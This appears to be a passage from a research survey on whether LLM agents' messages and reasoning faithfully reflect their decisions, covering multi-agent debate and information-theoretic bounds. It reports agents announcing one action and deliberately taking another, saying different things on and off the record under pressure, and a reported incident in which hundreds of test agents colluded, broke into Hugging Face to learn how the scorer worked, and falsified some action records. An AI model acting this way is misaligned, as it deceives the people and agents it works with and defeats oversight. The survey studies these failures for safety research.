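An agent breaks its announcement if it then takes a different action. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan. If an agent breaks 50 announcements and its plan named a different action in 45 of those cases, the rate is 90%.

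When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest share broken | Highest share broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

Claude had the lowest rate of broken announcements, 0%, and Llama had the highest, 98.6%, though the paper's summary gives this range as "for the same model". Each model's rate still varied so much between games that its rate in one poorly predicts its rate in another. Rates could also change quickly within a game. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second.

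Where agents broke their announcements most often, the plan had already named a different action more than 90% of the time. Such a plan might state that the agent will announce the cheap dish to gain trust and then order the expensive one. The message is false, but the private reasoning correctly predicts the action and gives a reason for it, so the reasoning may well be faithful. Faithfulness is therefore separate from honesty towards other agents, and members of a group can deceive each other even when their private reasoning is faithful.

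GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It broke about 29% of its announcements, and only 4.5% of those breaks appeared in its plan. Shi and colleagues call the rest impulsive. But an agent that hears someone else volunteer has a good reason to change its mind, so these breaks don't show that the plan misdescribed the agent's intentions at the time.

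The high premeditation rates partly reflect the design. The prompts for the second and third stages include the agent's private plan, so an agent that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" rereads this just before choosing. The plan may have caused the action, which would make it causally faithful, but then it isn't evidence of an intention that existed before the agent wrote it down. The first prompt also asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. Replacing the plan before the final stage, as researchers do with a single model's chain of thought, would show how much the action depends on it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is generated text that may not reflect the underlying computation, and they call the premeditation self-reported.

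The formula also has a problem in games with more than two actions. An agent might plan to contribute 0 tokens, announce 5 and then contribute 2. The written definition excludes this case, because the plan didn't predict the action, but the formula counts it as premeditated.

A broken announcement isn't always harmful. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points. GPT-5.2 groups broke their announcements at nearly the same rate but ordered the expensive dish, and they earned an average of 2.00.

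Announcements can also become accurate without any change in behaviour. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, both models ordered the expensive dish in every round. In the first round, about 90% of their announcements were false. By the fourth, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish, and the trust scores they gave each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. The Llama agent seemed to treat the announcements as commitments, while the Claude agents didn't.

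### Statements on and off the record

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, asked agents for a public response and a confidential one at every turn of a debate. Only the public responses entered the conversation. Two copies of a model discussed a promotion, a political bill or whether to submit a manuscript. The researchers gave them different roles, such as senior academic and junior researcher, but did not tell them to agree or to win. In some versions, the researchers added background that gave one agent something to lose by disagreeing, such as a future grant application that the publication could help.

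With this pressure, the agent's public and confidential positions differed in 39.9% of turns, compared with 2.8% without any added background. When the background instead supported the agent's own role, they differed in 0.5%. The promise of confidentiality therefore doesn't create the gap by itself, and neither does extra background. These are the rates for six of the ten models, with pressure from either a past event or an expected future one:

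| Model | No added background | Past pressure | Future pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

A low rate could mean that the agent disagreed openly despite the pressure, or that it gave in both publicly and confidentially. The rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

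In some confidential responses, agents named the pressure on them. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote that it had publicly sided with the committee to keep up momentum and honour its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient. The agent never saw its confidential responses when it wrote its public ones, so this response can't have been the reasoning that led to the public statement, even though it reads like the real reason. It answered a different prompt, and the model may have been working out afterwards why someone in that role would speak as it had. That explanation could still be correct. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore treat the confidential channel as a second output to compare with the public one, not as access to what the model believes.

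They also removed the stated positions and had a classifier compare the remaining text. When the agents were under pressure, the classifier judged 19.4% of the pairs contradictory. That is at most about half of the pairs in which the positions differed, so a monitor that compared only the arguments could miss many disagreements.

*Phantom Consensus*, by Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), uses "private" in another sense, to describe decisions that agents make alone. Four agents first decided alone whether to approve, block or review a case, such as a hiring decision. They then read ambiguous comments attributed to colleagues, decided again, and guessed what the others had decided in private. After the agents read the comments, the accuracy of their decisions fell from 77.0% to 29.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 78.7% to 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 47.3% of the cases given to Qwen, at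 least three of the four agents were right alone and at most one was right after reading the comments.

The agents had read something new, so a different answer may reflect a real change of mind, whereas the on- and off-the-record responses were based on the same information. The agents were also often wrong about one another. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged the others' private majority 77.1% of the time. The agents gave their decision and their guess in the same response, so the guess may have been a justification of the decision rather than the cause of the change.

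Sheshanarayana and colleagues then showed the agents one another's private decisions, which restored 99.6% of the right answers that Qwen had abandoned. This is consistent with the agents having held a false belief about the group that the disclosure corrected, but agents that just followed the majority would also have recovered, because most of the private decisions were right.

### Internal states of agents that yield

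Researchers can also compare an agent's public statement with its activations, which it doesn't write for any audience. *Silent Dissent* uses questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" The agent first answers Madrid. Three scripted peers then all answer Rome, and the agent answers again. If it now answers Rome while its activations still represent Spain, which nobody has mentioned, the activations contain a premise that conflicts with its answer.

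The researchers had first tried to read the agent's answer, a multiple-choice letter. They tested this by having a coordinator tell agents which letter to report. In 1,000 cases, the reading never ranked the agent's own letter first, so they tried to read the premise instead.

They used the Jacobian lens described earlier to check whether the premise was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens at selected layers, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated premise. If Spain appears in 90% of the readings and an unrelated country in 5%, the score is 0.85. An obvious worry is that the agent's earlier answer stays in the prompt, and the model could get from Madrid back to Spain. A second version therefore replaced the earlier answer with a note that the agent had submitted one:

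| Model | Yielded, earlier answer visible | Yielded, earlier answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The scores are for agents that yielded to the majority. With the earlier answer hidden, the scores were clearly above zero in all four models, so the models can compute the premise from the question alone while stating the majority's answer.

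Hiding a model's earlier answer from it also changed how often it yielded to its peers. On the same questions with the same peers, Qwen3.5-4B yielded 89% of the time when its answer was hidden and 8% when it was shown. Llama yielded less often when its answer was hidden. A conformity rate therefore means little without knowing whether the prompt showed the model its own earlier answer.

A model may represent a premise without believing it. It might compute Spain whenever it reads the question, regardless of the answer it is about to give. On average, the agents that yielded also represented a premise associated with the majority's answer. Better evidence comes from adding the direction for the original premise to the activations of agents that had yielded. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared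 with 8% and 9% when the direction for an unrelated premise was added. The researchers picked that strength after seeing the results, and the method had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator told agents to state a particular answer regardless of what they believed, the score was 0.04 or less in three of the four models. The agents' statements weren't evidence that they had changed their minds, yet the lens readings showed almost no trace of the original premise. In the first round of free debates after the initial answers, a vote based on the activation readings was no more accurate than a vote based on the agents' statements in any model.

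The agents in this study gave short answers without explaining them, so the study compares internal states with the agents' statements but not with their stated reasons. A closer test of faithfulness would ask agents to justify their answers after yielding. If an agent argued that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy while its activations still represented Spain, and restoring that representation's influence changed the answer, there would be good reason to doubt that the argument was faithful.

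### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

Wang's poker simulation shows how a comparison of this kind can find mismatches that don't exist, although its agents didn't send one another messages. Wang first used software that searched the agents' reasoning for phrases like "should raise" to check whether they did what they had concluded. It reported a mismatch in 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. But an agent that considers calling before it decides to raise mentions both actions, and the software often picked the wrong one. When the agents had to state their decision on a labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

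The agents wrote the step from reasoning to conclusion as four labelled lines: their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning with pot odds of 0.167. The rule required a raise for any chance above 0.217, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

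Of the 218 errors of this kind, 99.5% erred toward caution. Difficulty with comparing numbers should produce errors in both directions, so Haiku was probably giving weight to something outside the rule. Wang then told the agents to apply the rule mechanically, without qualifications about the quality of the hand. Misapplication fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Nearly all the remaining misapplications were cautious. In DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplication accounted for 8.4% of the errors that Wang could interpret, compared with a third in Haiku.

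Wang treats the rule as the agent's own, but the prompt supplied it and told the agents to write it out, so the rule line may not reflect how Haiku was deciding. The remark about marginal strength could be the more faithful part of the explanation. Even when the lines agree, that doesn't prove they are faithful, because an agent that was already going to raise could write a high chance of winning to justify it. Changing the estimate and letting the agent continue would test whether the estimate affects the decision.

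### Motives inferred from a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had these messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

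They used AI agents to tag the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive expressed in the reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

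The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. The figures in the first two rows are too close to support this by themselves. The conclusion rests more on a further classification of each agent's primary motive, in which about 60% were mainly seeking the scorer and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

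The agents' reasoning explains why they kept going after working out, early on, answers that would have earned a passing score. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's test included no such check.

The agents' activity gives some independent support. Before the attack, most of their shared activity was aimed at fooling the scorer. Interest in the attack fell when it produced nothing useful for that purpose, although many agents' runs also ended at about the same time. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether changing an agent's belief about the scorer would affect its decision to join the attack.

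The evidence has limits. The investigators relied heavily for their analysis on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so it may have described agents' motives too charitably. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and about 7% contained action records that agents had falsified. OpenAI also limited how much of the reasoning the report could quote directly, so many of its examples are paraphrases.

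The agents apparently showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators don't know why, but suggest it is possibly because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models may not have learned to adjust their reasoning for a scorer. If so, the reasoning may have been informative because of how OpenAI trained these models, and a developer that trains differently couldn't assume that its models' reasoning would be informative too.

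In their private reasoning, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these objections rarely stopped them. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and continued.

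## The proposed information-theoretic bound for groups of agents

Each of these experiments covers one kind of group in one set-up. A theorem could cover every group that communicates in a certain way, and Shin has proposed one for multi-agent debate. If agents see the evidence once and afterwards read only each other's messages, the information their messages carry about the evidence can't increase from one round to the next. This inequality is correct when its conditions hold, but many debates don't meet them. It also limits grounding, although Shin presents it as a bound on faithfulness.

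### The theorem and its proof

Write E for the evidence and O⁰, O¹, O² and so on for everything the agents write in each round. Shin defines the group's faithfulness in round t as I(E;Oᵗ), the mutual information between the evidence and that round's messages. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Every step uses the same model parameters.
2. The agents receive the evidence once, at the start.
3. Each round depends only on the previous round's messages and the parameters.
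4. The protocol treats all agents alike when it combines their outputs.

The evidence can then affect the second round only through the first. The theorem follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message can't add information about its source. To prove it, split the information in the first two rounds in two ways:

```
I(E; O⁰,O¹) = I(E;O⁰) + I(E;O¹|O⁰) = I(E;O⁰)   (O¹ depends on E only through O⁰)
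I(E; O⁰,O¹) = I(E;O¹) + I(E;O⁰|O¹) ≥ I(E;O¹)   (information is never negative)
```

So I(E;O¹) ≤ I(E;O⁰), and the same argument applies to every later round. In the earlier example, a friend's report of a coin toss was right 90% of the time and carried 0.531 bits. If a second friend hears only that report and passes it on correctly 90% of the time, the final report is right 82% of the time and carries 0.320 bits. The second friend can't recover the lost information without seeing the coin.

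The proof uses only the second and third conditions. The inequality would still hold if a different model wrote each round or if one agent chaired the debate. Shin writes that mixing models weakens the bound, but the proof does not require the models to match.

The inequality applies to all of a round's messages taken together, so individual messages can still become more informative. Suppose two agents read evidence that settles two unrelated yes/no facts. In the first round, one agent reports the first fact and the other reports the second. In the next round, both report both facts. Each round carries 2 bits in total, but the average per message rises from 1 bit to 2. Shin uses the average over agents to define the "Debate Trap", in which accuracy holds up while faithfulness falls. The theorem doesn't imply that this average falls, or even rule out a rise.

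Shin also claims, too strongly, that information is strictly lost whenever a step is non-injective, meaning that different sets of messages can lead to the same output. If every message reports whether a trial succeeded and opens with a randomly chosen greeting, deleting the greetings makes different messages identical but loses no information about the trial. The exact loss from one round to the next is I(E;Oᵗ|Oᵗ⁺¹), which is zero whenever the discarded detail is unrelated to the evidence. Shin's formula for the loss also gives zero in this example.

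A majority vote usually loses information. Shin points out that a vote among K options can carry at most log₂ K bits, or 1 bit for two options, however much evidence the agents read. But if the only question is whether the evidence supports a claim, a correct vote can carry all the information needed to answer it.

### What the quantity leaves out

The mutual information between the messages and the evidence doesn't depend on whether the messages are true. Suppose an agent reverses every fact it reads, so that "the patients improved" always becomes "the patients did not improve". Anyone who knows the rule can recover the evidence perfectly, so the messages keep all the information even though every statement in them is false.

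The quantity also doesn't depend on what caused the decision. In the drug-trial example, agent A could describe the trial accurately and in full while the private note determined its vote. Its message would carry as much information about the trial as possible but omit the reason for the vote. Conversely, an agent might read 20 facts, decide on the basis of one, and report only that one. Its message would carry much less information than the evidence, but it may be a faithful account of the decision. A limit on I(E;Oᵗ) therefore limits how well an ideal reader could reconstruct the evidence from the messages, which is closer to grounding and is not a limit on faithfulness.

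### Whether debates are closed systems

In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), the debate prompt gives each agent its own and its peers' latest responses, then repeats the full question. A maths problem or exam question contains all the evidence the agents get, so every round supplies that evidence again. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), the prompt for each discussion round includes the question, a shared briefing and the agent's private notes. Shin replies that debates which supply the evidence again fall outside the bound. This is consistent, but it means the bound doesn't cover many of the debates people run.

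The bound can survive if the prompt repeats only the question and the evidence is a separate document. A repeated question can still restore some information about the evidence, since a question about vitamin D suggests a document about vitamin D. Conditioning on the question, Q, removes this effect:

```
I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹|Q) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ|Q)
```

This version covers agents that read a document once, can't look at it again, and keep only the latest round of messages.

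Shin suggests extending the theorem to a single model's chain of thought, assuming each step depends only on the one before, and argues that longer internal reasoning loses more information. Shin presents the extension as conditional and untested. An ordinary transformer doesn't meet the condition, because it attends to the whole prompt each time it writes a token. Even with the evidence deleted from the prompt, the model could still read all its earlier steps, and because that record only grows, it can't lose information. The bound would apply only if the model worked from its latest step alone.

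A companion theorem covers open systems. If each round keeps all the earlier output and adds text written with access to the evidence, information about the evidence can't fall. Keeping the earlier output is enough to guarantee this, even if the added text is meaningless. A debate that keeps its full transcript therefore doesn't lose information either, whether or not the agents can reread the evidence. Access to the evidence matters because it makes an increase possible.

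### The experiments

Shin tested 16 set-ups, mainly with GPT-4o, on 300 claims from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, and 1,000 from FEVER, which uses Wikipedia. The evidence-support score works in three steps:

1. A language model splits a response into separate claims.
2. For each claim, software finds the passage of evidence that supports it best. If a passage entails the claim, the claim gets a similarity score between 0 and 1. Otherwise it gets 0.
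3. The claims' scores are averaged.

If a response makes four claims, and the evidence entails two of them with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. These are some of the SciFact results:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Support score | Share of baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent answering directly (baseline) | 58.8% | 0.349 | 100% |
| SocraSynth debate | 48.1% | 0.213 | 61% |
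| Debate with retrieval | 49.4% | 0.204 | 58% |
| DebateCV | 51.7% | 0.200 | 57% |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 | 1.7% |
| Questioning without rereading the evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 | 88% |
| Questioning with checks against the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 | 98% |

DebateCV is Shin's main example of the trap. It kept 88% of the baseline's accuracy, but its support score fell by 43%. The lower score means that a smaller share of its claims were well supported, or that its claims resembled the evidence less closely. That would matter to someone who relied on the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the agents misdescribed how they reached their answers.

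Shin describes the vote's output as a verdict of about 30 characters and acknowledges that a vote tally has no claims to check. This explains the vote's score of 0.006 more simply than lost information does, because a correct verdict can carry a full bit about the evidence and still score zero. Scoring the messages that led to the vote would have addressed a different question, but a more useful one.

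Shin says that the score doesn't estimate mutual information, and relies instead on the set-ups ranking in the order the theorem predicts. The scores follow that order only loosely. Questioning without rereading the evidence scored 0.308, well above the debate with retrieval, at 0.204, so the format of the exchange seems to matter at least as much as access to the evidence. In the SocraSynth debate, the score fell from 0.156 in round 1 to 0.125 in round 4, then rose to 0.131 in round 5. Mutual information couldn't rise in a closed system, though a noisy substitute for it could. Shin also describes another set-up, UDPO, as having almost no support, but lists its score as 0.207.

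Checking against the evidence restored 98% of the baseline score, but accuracy was more than 10 points below the baseline. Shin says the method is for cases where the reasoning has to be defensible, not for getting the most answers right. The results also provide little evidence about how information builds up over rounds, because 90% of the runs stopped after a single check. The most relevant comparison is between the two kinds of questioning, and the kind with evidence checks scored significantly higher. However, access to the evidence is not the only difference between them, because the checking step also answers without seeing the original claim or the earlier reasoning.

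On FEVER, the vote's score again fell almost to zero. SocraSynth again scored below the baseline, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 on SciFact. FEVER didn't test the recovery, because the model generated its own "evidence" for the checks.

### Raters who barely agreed

Shin planned to compare the support score with human ratings of faithfulness. Ten people each rated 30 FEVER items in Korean, and three people each rated 200 SciFact items in English, on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters, measured by a multi-rater κ, was at most 0.018. In the English group, all three raters gave the same rating to only 4.5% of items, and their ratings differed by at least three points on 25%. Shin then decided not to calculate the planned correlation.

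Two people took part in both groups. One person's average rating was 0.8 points lower in one group than in the other, while the second person's was 1.4 points higher in that same group. Shin treats these shifts as evidence that the raters were inconsistent. But the two groups rated different texts on different subjects, so we would expect even a consistent rater's average to change somewhat. To test consistency, the same person would have to rate the same items twice. The English raters also agreed somewhat better on the simpler question of whether a response contained an unsupported claim, with pairwise κ between 0.15 and 0.58.

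Unreliable human ratings can't validate the score. Shin argues that its rankings are more stable than human judgement, because two different models for splitting responses into claims ranked the set-ups identically. But that check covered only three set-ups, and two random rankings of three items match one time in six. Another established measure, FActScore, which checks whether individual claims are factually correct, reversed an important comparison, giving the SocraSynth debate 0.59 and the baseline 0.32. Shin attributes this to debate producing true statements that the supplied evidence doesn't support. That may be right, but it means that the conclusion about debate depends on whether a researcher measures factual correctness or support from the supplied evidence.

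### A related result about accuracy

Choi and colleagues had already proved a different result, about how often agents in a debate are right. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, each agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose five agents each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, and adding the five answers to each agent's counts gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the probability rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%, but the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, stays at 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals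 its current value is called a martingale. The result requires an agent's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself.

Voting can still help, because a majority of independent agents is often right when some of them are wrong. These are the average accuracies on seven benchmarks with five agents:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
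|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues found that the average agent's accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, but the vote can still get worse because debate makes the agents' errors more alike, as the earlier calculation of effective voters showed. The model doesn't fit Qwen's results on arithmetic, though. If debate only made the agents agree, the group should have ended up about as accurate as one agent, which was right 81% of the time. Instead, Qwen's groups were right 67% of the time after five rounds, compared with 99% for a vote without debate.

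The model treats a message as a vote and ignores its argument. Real agents might adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones because right answers have better arguments, which would raise accuracy. When the researchers told agents to keep any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 75%, still below the accuracy of a vote without debate.

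The two results make different predictions, although Shin calls them parallel. Under the data processing inequality, information can fall but cannot rise, whereas in the martingale model an agent's expected accuracy stays the same. Neither result shows whether an agent's reasons explain its answer.

### Shared evidence and split evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proved a result that covers many of the debates outside Shin's theorem. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that every agent has, X the private evidence of all the agents together, and H the full transcript. Then:

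```
I(Y;H|S) ≤ I(Y;X|S)
```

The agents' messages depend on the answer only through the evidence, so the transcript can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. If all agents have the same evidence, X adds nothing to S, so the right side is zero and discussion can't add information. This holds even if the agents reread the evidence in every round and keep the whole transcript, because the proof compares the transcript with the evidence instead of comparing one round with the next. The proof assumes that the agents get no outside feedback, such as the results of running code.

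Like the single-model bound, the result applies to an ideal reader. A real model that keeps getting a long multiplication wrong might still learn a great deal from a peer's worked solution, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi doesn't claim to prove that debate must do worse than voting. In a test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama-3.1-8B, five agents debating for three rounds were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a vote among 16 independent answers. The vote used fewer tokens, but the difference in accuracy could be chance.

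When the evidence is split among agents, discussion can add information, and sometimes the evidence is useful only with all the pieces together. Suppose three agents each see one fair coin flip, and Y is whether the number of heads is odd. The three results together determine Y, but if one agent's message is missing, the other two give no information about it.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, split documents among three agents that forecast the answers to 375 prediction-market questions. The agents were right 77.9% of the time, and the method beat the strongest single-agent and multi-agent alternatives by 4–8 percentage points. Splitting the documents may have made the agents' errors less alike and led them to use the documents better, but it didn't create information, since one agent could have read them all.

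According to the proposed bound, which is based on Shin's theorem, agents that exchange only probabilities can't gain information, and sharing reasons removes this limit. But the theorem doesn't apply to the agents in the proposal, because they receive their own documents again in every round. An agent can also learn about documents it hasn't seen from another agent's probability.

### Gains that groups miss

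In *PACE*, five agents also had to choose among four job candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. The results over 200 cases were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated cases | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among agents with split evidence (fitted estimate) | 10.9% |

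Random guessing would score 25%. Debate scored higher than voting, but it scored lower with the real messages than with messages about an unrelated case. All the agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. When an agent and all four of its peers favoured the same wrong candidate, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with unrelated messages. The real messages seem to have reinforced the error that the shared evidence encouraged. However, the experiment used only one small model, and the debate with unrelated messages used 48% more tokens.

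HiddenBench, from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), is broader, with 65 tasks and 15 models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Each agent also knows a different one of four facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts suggest that both towns will be cut off, so the best choice is the hill, which is still reachable by road. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

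Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents did best, at 67.1%, but a single Gemini agent with all the facts scored 98.1%. People had similar trouble on three of the tasks, with 38.5% correct after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts.

Task selection explains part of the contrast. For 57 of the 65 tasks, GPT-4.1 had to succeed at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with split facts before discussion. The filter didn't limit how much discussion could help, so the low scores after discussion still show that groups missed an available gain.

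A low score alone doesn't show where the information was lost. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three possibilities: the message format can't carry the information, the sender leaves it out, or the receiver fails to use it. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each can only report a 50% chance that they match, so exchanging probabilities reveals nothing, while exchanging the connector types settles the question. The format loses 1 bit:

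```
loss from the format = I(Y;X|S,R)
```

Here R is the set of probabilities that the agents would report if they calculated perfectly. In a synthetic task with nine levels of loss, the drop in Qwen3.5-27B's performance matched the calculated loss to within 0.02 nats. Receivers can fail even when they have all the information. In another task, the model got a complete table of 1,024 entries and answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, or all 25 when it had more room to reason. If we separate missing information from receiver error, the low disclosure rate in *PACE* suggests that senders left information out.

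### What a bound on group faithfulness would need

All these results concern how much messages reveal about the evidence or the right answer. A bound on faithfulness would have to concern what produced the group's decision, including inputs that the messages never mention. As with a single model, researchers can't determine this from transcripts alone, so they would have to change inputs such as agent A's private note and run the group again.

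The bounds that Fu and colleagues derived for a single model could extend to groups, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on how many agents wrote the text. In the earlier example, a hint raised the share of one answer from 20% to 50%, so it caused at least 60% of those answers. If the note had the same effect on "no" decisions, and a monitor that read all the messages reported the note's influence in 6% of those decisions, the monitor could have detected at most 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 10% of the decisions that the note caused.

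This would bound what the group's messages disclose, but only about one influence that a researcher already suspects. It would also miss redundant causes, such as two notes that are each enough by themselves to produce the decision, unless the researcher removed them together.

A usable bound would also have to allow for agents that reread their prompts, keep earlier messages and have private memory. The inequality in *PACE* allows for all three because it includes the full evidence and the full transcript. Finally, researchers would need a way to estimate the quantity the bound limits. Chu and Shen could check their calculation because they built tasks with known probabilities. In an ordinary debate nobody knows those probabilities, and a support score can't replace them unless researchers show how the two are linked.
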